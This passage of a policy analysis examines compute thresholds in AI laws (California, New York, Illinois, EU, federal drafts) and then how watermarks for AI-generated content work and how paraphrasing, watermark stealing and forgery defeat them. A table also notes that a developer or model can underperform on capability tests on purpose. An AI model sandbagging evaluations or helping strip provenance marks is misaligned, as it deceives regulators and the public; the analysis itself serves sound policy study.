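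People often misdescribe that revenue condition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws apply the revenue test only to "large frontier developers". A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 is still a frontier developer, with lighter duties such as publishing a report when it releases the model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with revenue below $500 million, which is true of the duty to publish a safety framework but not of these lighter duties. Anthropic was more careful about the compute figure when it endorsed the bill, calling 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warning that some powerful models might not be covered.

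New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same compute figure with two provisions that California's law did not have. It set a $100 million floor on compute cost and extended the law to distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

Removing the cost floor broadens the law, while removing distilled models narrows it. On Clark's prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost just over $100 million in 2024, so the floor would have excluded almost nothing at first. If the price of compute halved, the same run would cost $52 million and fall below the floor, and only runs above roughly 1.9 × 10^26 operations would remain covered. The floor would have raised the effective threshold year by year as prices fell, without any amendment to the law. Without it, the law will cover increasingly cheap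 training runs. Distilled models are a known weak point of the compute proxy because they can inherit much of a larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The deletions made New York's law more consistent with California's but removed the only clause that addressed this weakness.

Illinois matched California's definition in SB 315. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which Mollenkamp describes as a 269-page discussion draft. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and the states' definition of a large developer, and adds a revenue floor of $50 million for "frontier developers" in general. A developer below that floor that crossed the compute threshold would have duties under California law but none under the federal draft. The draft would also suspend state laws on model development for three years. LawAI,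 a legal research institute, notes that it was released for comment and has not been formally introduced. The same two sponsors introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

| Text | Date | Figure (operations) | Added conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
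| EU AI Act | Adopted June 2024 | 10^25 | Developer may rebut the presumption | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | 10^26 | Cost above $100 million; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | December 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; distilled models covered | Amended before taking effect |
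| New York RAISE Act, amended | March 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | 10^26 | $50 million revenue for any frontier developer; more duties for large ones | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's framework | June 2026 | 10^25 | Also $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Company proposal; basis of a draft bill |

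All the state laws keep the restriction to foundation models and the idea of sparing small developers, but drafters now base the exemption on the company's revenue instead of the cost of training the model. Revenue has no direct connection with what the model can do. None of the texts keeps the automatic fall in the threshold. SB 53 and the federal draft have yearly reviews of their definitions instead, which can easily leave the number unchanged.

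The six American texts that use 10^26 all trace back to one executive order, and nobody seems to have re-derived the number since, so they count as a single source for it. Copying did help developers, who can make one calculation for several states.

### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, was the first prominent American proposal to depart from 10^26. It would cover Anthropic and other developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

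On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

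David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected the next day in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces its opening. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the point on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed figure, and that compliance costs would weigh most on small firms and help their richer rivals.

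Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the leading edge, but the worry about startups is weaker if the bill keeps the framework's second condition. A firm with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would not meet that condition, whatever it trained. Startups could still be covered "eventually" as they grow, but a company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue is no longer small. The spending condition could still catch a young, heavily funded laboratory with no revenue. Sacks could also point to New York, where a condition accompanying the compute threshold was removed within months of the law's signing.

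Anthropic's main public reply dealt largely with other complaints. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended or promised to revise the bill's treatment of state laws, its procedure for blocking a model, and its "risk thresholds", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The risk thresholds, which are easy to confuse with the compute figure, let a court block a model only if it threatens to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The pressure over these thresholds came from safety advocates who thought the bill too weak. One was Hashim (2026), whose *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* compared the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act.

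Amodei came closest to answering the question about small companies in August, when he responded to an earlier charge that Anthropic wanted rules that would entrench large firms. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that the company tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a set level of revenue or spending.

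The two sides use "frontier" in different senses, both of which were already present in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models by their potential for dangerous capabilities, but some of its authors would have preferred to define them as models that go beyond what already exists. The choice hardly mattered when the most advanced models were also the only ones that could plausibly be dangerous. Sacks measures the distance to the leading models, which implies a threshold far above 10^25. Anthropic ties its framework's scope to "training requirements for potentially dangerous models" and expects the compute needed for such models to fall, which implies a threshold that stays the same or falls.

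Heim and Koessler had listed better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. They had listed evidence that the models above it pose little risk, and growth in the number of poorly funded developers it catches, as reasons to raise it. Deciding whether to move the threshold requires evidence about what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can now do, which neither Sacks's comparison with 10^27 nor the revenue test provides. Anthropic's framework indexes its $500 million revenue figure to inflation. The compute figure, which Anderljung and colleagues had originally wanted to index, stays fixed until a government agency reviews it.

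## What training-compute thresholds capture now

A training-compute threshold packs four beliefs into one number:

- Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
- More capable models tend to be more dangerous.
- A fixed amount of compute goes on picking out the same kind of model.
- A model's capability depends on the compute spent training it, not on the compute spent running it.

Training compute still correlates with capability, though less closely than in 2023. Nobody has good measurements of how capability relates to danger. Researchers expected any fixed compute threshold to become outdated, even as they proposed one. Until late 2024, it was reasonable to believe that running a trained model for longer added little to its capability.

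### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone checking a model against a threshold can start from the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where C is training compute in operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains the factor of six. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula ignores the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, because its share of the compute is small when the training texts are short.

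Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

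Developers often publish neither N nor D. The research institute Epoch AI then estimates compute from the hardware and the length of the training run. If it can't do that, it uses benchmark scores, looking at how much compute other models needed to score as well. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that this method puts at 2 × 10^25 could therefore easily be below the European threshold.

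### From compute to capability and danger

Compute predicts capability best among models of the same age and design. When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's commentary *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

By the summer of 2025, training compute tracked capability less closely. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, took 6.6 × 10^25. If both estimates are right, one of the best models of that summer used about an eighth of Grok 4's compute and only three times as much as GPT-4, and it falls outside the American laws that set their threshold at 10^26. GPT-5's legal status is less certain than its efficiency, because it would cross that threshold if its training compute were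 a little over 50% above the estimate.

Progress has also sped up without a matching jump in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that steady growth cannot by itself explain why the score began to climb faster.

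How dangerous a capable model is depends on more than the model itself. Heim and Koessler name three other factors: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people are willing and able to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Polls from June and September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. These results suggest that a stronger model need not visibly increase everyday harm within a few months, but a poll of the public would not detect the risk of a rare catastrophe, which is the main worry behind the thresholds.

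Some dangerous models may need little compute. Specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein structures, generally take about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether any compute threshold makes sense for these tools, since data quality matters much more and researchers have not established good scaling laws.

### How fast a fixed figure erodes

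Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, the original amount has shrunk by a factor of r^t. If a capability took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and r is 3, then in 2026 it takes

10^26 / 3^3 = 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below even the European threshold, so a developer could now build the kind of model that the American executive order was written for without reaching either threshold.

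The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 in 2023 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

All these rates appear in the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold in its own calculation and cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 3- to 60-fold.

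A sustained rate of 60 is hard to believe. It would mean that 4.6 × 10^20 operations can now produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 in 2023. At the speed Clark assumed for an H100 chip, one chip could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in under a week, for about $320. It is very unlikely that a single rented chip can now match a model that would have taken more computation than any on the market in 2023. The highest rates more plausibly reflect short bursts of progress on particular tests.

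The estimates differ partly because researchers hold different things fixed. Some measure the compute needed to reach a given loss, which falls smoothly as compute increases. Others measure the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, which can jump, and which can also be improved after pre-training with little extra compute. Benchmark comparisons also tend to rest on few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year. The median was about 10, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because there was so little data.

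Gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient over a decade, while an earlier study estimated 22,000 times. These totals average out to 2.3 and 2.7 times a year, so the estimates are closer than they look. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, however, the gain over the decade may have been only 20 times, or 1.35 times a year. Some improvements help mainly at large scale, and the legal thresholds are set at that scale.

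The gains also arrived unevenly. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and data. Developers had made both changes before any legislature adopted a threshold, so the average for that decade is weak evidence about the years since.

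Even so, training that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would fall below the European threshold by 2026 if training efficiency improves by more than a factor of about 2.2 a year. Most estimates for large models are higher than that, though some only slightly. A drafter can safely rely on the direction of change, but none of these rates is settled enough to write into a formula.

### How many models are above the thresholds

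As spending on training grows, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the research organisation GovAI, projects future training compute and divides it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. Its starting point is April 2025, with about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The projection for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one, with the number of newly covered models growing every year.

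Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, the performance each dollar buys and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that smaller runs will be distributed below it much as they have been since 2010, and draws the expected number of new models from that distribution. Its low and high scenarios vary spending, the number of models and how many developers stay close to the lead.

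| Source | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more that it could not rule out | 1, and perhaps a second |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| GovAI, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (range: 103 to 306) | 81 (range: 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

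Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that are notable, for instance because they are widely used or highly cited, so its figures are not counts of legally regulated models. It also counts versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model made from it, DeepSeek-R1, count once. A regulator that treats a heavily modified version as a new model would get a higher number.

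The newest models in the published count date from mid-2025, so the count cannot be used to test the forecast for January 2027, now four weeks away. Limited disclosure is also a problem. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If leading runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have passed 10^27 by the end of 2025. Sacks's claim that leading models now take about 10^27 is therefore plausible, but no public estimate for an actual model confirms it.

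The European drafters wanted the 10^25 threshold to single out the most advanced models. It no longer does that, because it covers 33 models and will probably cover well over a hundred by 2028. GovAI also tried a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

### Inference, distillation and reinforcement learning

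Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that Google reported using 60% of its machine-learning energy for inference, not training, between 2019 and 2021. Legislators could still ignore inference because most of it went into serving more users, and running a language model for longer on one question did little to improve the answer.

Reasoning models changed that. A developer can have a model write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and pick the best. At two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. Using 100,000 times as many on a hard question takes 8 × 10^19, which is less than 1/400,000 of what Meta used to train the model. None of this inference compute counts toward the legal total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary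 code contain nothing about inference. It suggests that a capability that once took 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 with enough inference, though these figures are illustrative, not measured.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that performance often levels off as inference increases, so a model like GPT-4 might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. On one reasoning test, though, scores kept improving over a 10,000-fold range. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses need a great deal of inference, only the owners of large clusters, which a government can monitor, will have enough computing power for them.

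Including inference in the threshold is hard. A developer knows the total training compute when the model is finished, but inference compute varies with each user and question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a second, lower training threshold for some systems, which would at least rely on a figure the developer can calculate in advance.

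Distillation weakens the link in a different way, because the smaller model benefits from a training run that somebody else has already paid for. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1-405B write a trillion tokens of text and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them:

- Writing the text takes 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

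Even if the developer counts the compute used to generate the synthetic text, in line with the EU's recital, the total is about 8.6 × 10^23, only 2% of the large model's training compute and less than a tenth of the European threshold. The small model will not match the large one on every task, but it can come close on the tasks that the text covers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add in *Beyond FLOPs* that a threshold might lead developers to use such methods simply to avoid regulation, or to stop training just below the threshold.

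Reinforcement learning complicates the measurement of training compute. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Heim and Koessler's figure of about 1% for fine-tuning was the usual share in 2024, but the highest they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model, was 14%. Adding 14% to a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would take it over the European threshold, while adding 1% would not. A developer therefore needs to know exactly which operations count, including whether those spent on failed attempts do.

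Even if thresholds counted all compute, the total would not track capability as it once did, because an operation used for reinforcement learning does not add the same capability as one used for pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model whose pre-training used a third of the compute set by the European threshold. Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models like OpenAI's o1, since extra inference also raises those scores. Regulators who want to check such a model's compute depend on what the developer tells them.

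### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the thresholds before reasoning models existed. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called them, as then implemented, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She also noted that no deployed model met the executive order's criteria, so the order addressed hypothetical future models rather than harms from models already in use. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on her essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside them and clearer rules for counting operations.

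Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism but still defend the thresholds, because they want to use compute only as a first filter. If the filter wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer only has to submit a notification and run some tests. Developers also cannot easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model.

They also went through the alternatives and found that each has serious problems as a first filter:

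| Measure | Advantage | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Closer to the risk | Need a trained model; results shift with small changes in prompts; cannot prove that an ability is absent; a developer or a model can underperform on purpose |
| Estimates of risk | Address harm directly | Little historical data and a vast number of scenarios |
| Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms | Allows for gains in efficiency | No agreed yardstick; outsiders would need to know the company's methods |
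| Number of parameters | Easy to count | Mixtures of experts and pruning change the number without a matching change in ability |
| Number of users | Shows how far a failure could spread | Unknown before release |

This is a strong argument for using compute to decide who must notify a regulator and test a model. It is weaker support for a law that places no requirements on developers below the threshold, because what matters then is how many dangerous models the filter misses. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to be incremental and thought them unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. OpenAI released its first reasoning models the same year. Heim and Koessler had also warned that pre-training might come to matter less, so their framework allows for that change, though they expected it to be slow. Ansari, who wrote in September 2026 and knew about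 reasoning models, still considers training compute a useful pre-screen.

A law can partly make up for a poor compute threshold by letting regulators cover models that fall below it. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out, California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks but left them to possible future legislation, so a model the threshold misses is a more serious problem in California than in the EU.

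### Whether to raise or lower the figure

People who agree that a threshold is out of date can want to move it in opposite directions. Suppose a legislature chose 10^25 in 2023 and is updating it for 2026. If the rule is meant for the leading models, the threshold should rise with their training compute. Growth of fivefold a year would make it 125 times as high, or about 1.3 × 10^27. If the rule is meant for models above a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level. A threefold reduction each year would lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23. The two updated thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,400.

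The two thresholds would cover very different groups of companies. No publicly known model reaches the higher one. The lower one is close to 10^23, and by May 2025 Epoch AI had found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

Proposals to change the thresholds differ according to what the threshold triggers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European figure to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Barnett, writing about an international agreement that would ban training above a threshold, argues that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Under such a ban, a single missed model could defeat the purpose. Under a rule that only requires paperwork, covering hundreds of models could use up the regulator's time for little gain in safety.

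The EU Act supports both readings. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models but gives no date for the comparison. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, which would require the compute threshold to rise. But the Act regulates these models because of systemic risk, and a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still pose that risk after better models exist.

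A given level of capability may become less harmful over time for other reasons, such as better defences. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold based on danger might need to fall. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run of a given size but do not change what the resulting model can do. The Act nevertheless lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for the Commission to amend the threshold, which Heim and Koessler suspect is a misunderstanding. Raising the threshold for that reason would spare smaller developers but leave equally capable models unexamined.

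A checker who finds a compute threshold in a legal text should therefore find out its purpose before suggesting a new number. If the drafters wanted to watch the leading developers, a figure tied to the largest recent training run works. If they were worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should be low enough to catch any model that might have it, and the duties that apply should then depend on the results of a test for that ability.

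## Watermark robustness in disclosure laws

Several disclosure laws require providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. Such a law can rest on the claim that a mark helps people label content when nobody is trying to remove it, which has fairly good support, within limits. Or it can rest on the stronger claim that a mark still identifies AI content when somebody is trying to hide where it came from. This stronger claim has failed for many different designs, and there is a general argument that it cannot hold.

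### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that much later research builds on. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each choice it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret rule to select a share of the vocabulary as favoured, then raises the scores of those tokens before the model chooses. The favoured set changes from token to token, so a reader sees no pattern. Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the sets afterwards and count the favoured tokens without access to the model.

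A person who writes T tokens without knowing the rule will use about gT favoured ones by chance. The detector counts the actual number, k, and works out how many standard deviations it lies above chance:

z = (k − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

A text of 200 tokens with g = 0.25 would contain 50 favoured tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the text contains 90, then z = 40 / 6.1 ≈ 6.5, well above the cutoff of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. If someone then rewords the text and the count falls to 62, z drops to 12 / 6.1 ≈ 2 and the detector no longer flags the text, although it still has 12 more favoured tokens than chance would predict.

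Rewording weakens the watermark quickly because each favoured set depends on the token before it, so changing one word also disturbs the score of the next. If a fraction r of the words change at random, only about (1 − r)² of the original surplus of 40 survives. On that estimate, z drops below 4 once 22% of the words have changed, and the count falls to 62 at about 45%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an editor who knew the rule would have to change roughly a quarter of a long text to remove a stricter version of the mark. They offered this as evidence that removal is hard. It is a lot of work by hand, but paraphrasing software can do it in seconds.

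Watermarks are much harder to remove from longer texts, because the surplus of favoured tokens grows in proportion to T, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of T. A reworded text with the same 31% of favoured tokens would reach the cutoff again at about 830 tokens. Kirchenbauer and several of the same colleagues tested this in a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. After people had thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

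Even unedited watermarked text can go undetected if its wording is predictable. A model will nearly always write "Obama" after "Barack", whether or not the watermarking rule favours that word. In the 2023 experiments, the detector identified 98.4% of about 500 unedited passages of 200 tokens. Most of the passages it missed had left the model little choice of words, including some that were near copies of human writing the model had memorised.

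False alarms are rare but matter when a detector checks millions of texts. A z-score cutoff of 4 should wrongly flag about 30 human-written texts per million. That figure comes from an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the z-score produces more false alarms than expected. For the 200-token example, an exact binomial calculation gives about 60 per million.

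### Image watermarks and signed metadata

An image has much more room for a watermark than text does. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour image contains about three million brightness values, compared with 200 word choices in the example above. A designer can repeat a hidden message many times across the image so that it survives compression or cropping. But someone who wants to remove it can also alter many pixels without a viewer noticing.

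Provenance metadata, unlike a watermark, does not change the picture itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the metadata that its model Claude attaches to image files as a small, cryptographically signed note that follows the C2PA industry standard. Nobody can alter the note without breaking the signature, or forge one without the signing key, so it is better evidence of origin than a watermark. It is also far easier to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture but not the note. Plain text pasted into a message cannot carry metadata, so a provider that wants to mark it has to put the mark in the wording itself.

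### From company promises to law

The claim entered policy in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. In its fact sheet, the government described mechanisms "to ensure that users know when content is AI generated" and said they would reduce fraud and deception. In an executive order that October, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content. The order's definition of watermarking included the claim about robustness, which later laws kept but qualified.

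| Text | Content covered | Wording on robustness | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Audio and visual | "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" | None |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Any AI output, including text | Information "which is typically difficult to remove" | "typically" |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), 2024 | Audio, image, video and text | "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" | "as far as this is technically feasible" |
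| California AI Transparency Act, 2024, amended 2025 | Image, video and audio | "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" | "to the extent it is technically feasible" |
| China's labelling measures, 2025 | Text, image, audio, video and virtual scenes | Providers must label file metadata; the measures only encourage watermarks | No requirement that the mark resist removal |

The table shows only part of the European hedge, because Article 50(2) also requires providers to take account of the limits of each type of content, the cost, and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Recital 133 lists watermarks alongside metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints, as the European Commission (2026) notes in its guidelines of 20 July. A provider can therefore comply without treating a watermark as sufficient on its own.

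California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and offer a free tool that detects it. The 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to 2 August 2026 but did not change the wording on removal. It also requires large online platforms, from 2027, to look for provenance data in the content they distribute and not to knowingly strip it out. Those duties make sense if marks are mostly lost through neglect, while the original wording on removal seems to have been written to guard against people determined to remove them.

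China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms classify content as confirmed AI content if they find a hidden label, possible if the user declares it, and suspected if they find only technical traces of generation. The measures also forbid people to maliciously delete, alter or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Chinese regulators thus rely on a legal prohibition against tampering, whereas California's legislators asked for a technical barrier to it.

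### The impossibility argument

A week after the executive order, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) posted *Watermarks in the Sand*, which argues that no watermark can resist a determined attacker. By a strong watermark they mean one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without clearly making the content worse. They prove that no such watermark can exist if two premises hold:

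- The attacker can tell whether a changed version is still a good answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make small changes that often keep the quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

Most requests have an enormous number of good answers. The detector can treat only a small share of them as watermarked, or it would flag too many texts that nobody marked. An attacker who changes a watermarked answer enough, while keeping it good, will therefore almost certainly end up with one the detector does not flag. This holds however the watermark works, even if the attacker knows neither the scheme nor its secret key. Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on three text watermarks, including the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and removed all three with little loss of quality.

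Both premises are plausible for ordinary prose and pictures. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so the attacker can use a weaker model than the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues expect both premises to become easier to satisfy as AI improves. The premises are less plausible for specialised material. For example, someone who cannot follow a long technical proof cannot tell whether a reworded version is still correct.

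The result does not establish how much it costs to remove a watermark, so removal could still cost more than many people would pay. It also does not rule out watermarks that survive a fixed list of changes, such as compression or the replacement of one word in ten, and it does not apply to people who never try to remove the mark.

### Removal and forgery

Experiments on images agree with the theory. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked several leading image watermarks without access to their detectors. Even for the most resistant design, the detector found the mark in only 43% of the attacked images. In a public competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the marks with negligible damage to the images (Shamshad et al., 2025). These tests used research watermarks. A company that keeps its design secret and limits access to its detector may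 do better, but few outsiders can check whether it does.

For text, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that an attacker could learn enough about a watermarking scheme's secret rule to remove and forge its mark. The attack cost under $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. They tested published schemes related to the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, so the figures do not directly apply to commercial systems with other designs.

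Disclosure laws address watermark forgery less than watermark removal. A forged mark can make a genuine photograph look AI-generated, or make one company appear responsible for another's output. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) demonstrates forgery of a type of watermark that researchers had considered especially robust. The attacks required only one watermarked image and no access to the model that had made it.

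Robustness can itself make misuse easier, as Pang and colleagues pointed out in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). A mark that survives light editing also survives a light edit that reverses the meaning. In the 200-token example, changing five words affects the scores of at most ten tokens, so the count cannot fall below 80, or z below about 4.9. The detector would still link the text to the provider, although the provider's model never made the altered statement. A legislature that asks for more robustness makes this misattribution harder to prevent, unless it also requires a check for whether the content has changed.

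Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks its words and can usually leave out the watermarking step, so an attacker may not need to remove a watermark from the text.

### Watermarks in commercial products

The best-documented commercial system is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Its text version compares candidate words in a series of knockout rounds. In each round, a secret key and the preceding few words assign every candidate a 0 or a 1, and candidates with a 1 win. The detector averages these values over the whole text. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text scores higher. Google DeepMind's paper in *Nature* (2024) reports a trial on about 20 million responses from its Gemini models, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. This is good evidence that a provider can mark text on a large scale without a noticeable loss of quality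 for users. The trial did not test whether marks survive later changes to the text, and the paper lists forgery and deliberate removal among the method's weaknesses.

Anthropic uses a version of the same method in Claude models launched since 2 August 2026. The company says light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but a rewrite that replaces every word will. It also says the mark is weak in short or factual passages and in most code, and cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that a person's own writing may test positive after Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated it. Translation is the clearest case, because Claude chooses every word while the ideas remain the author's. Anthropic expects light proofreading to make too few changes for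 the watermark to be detectable.

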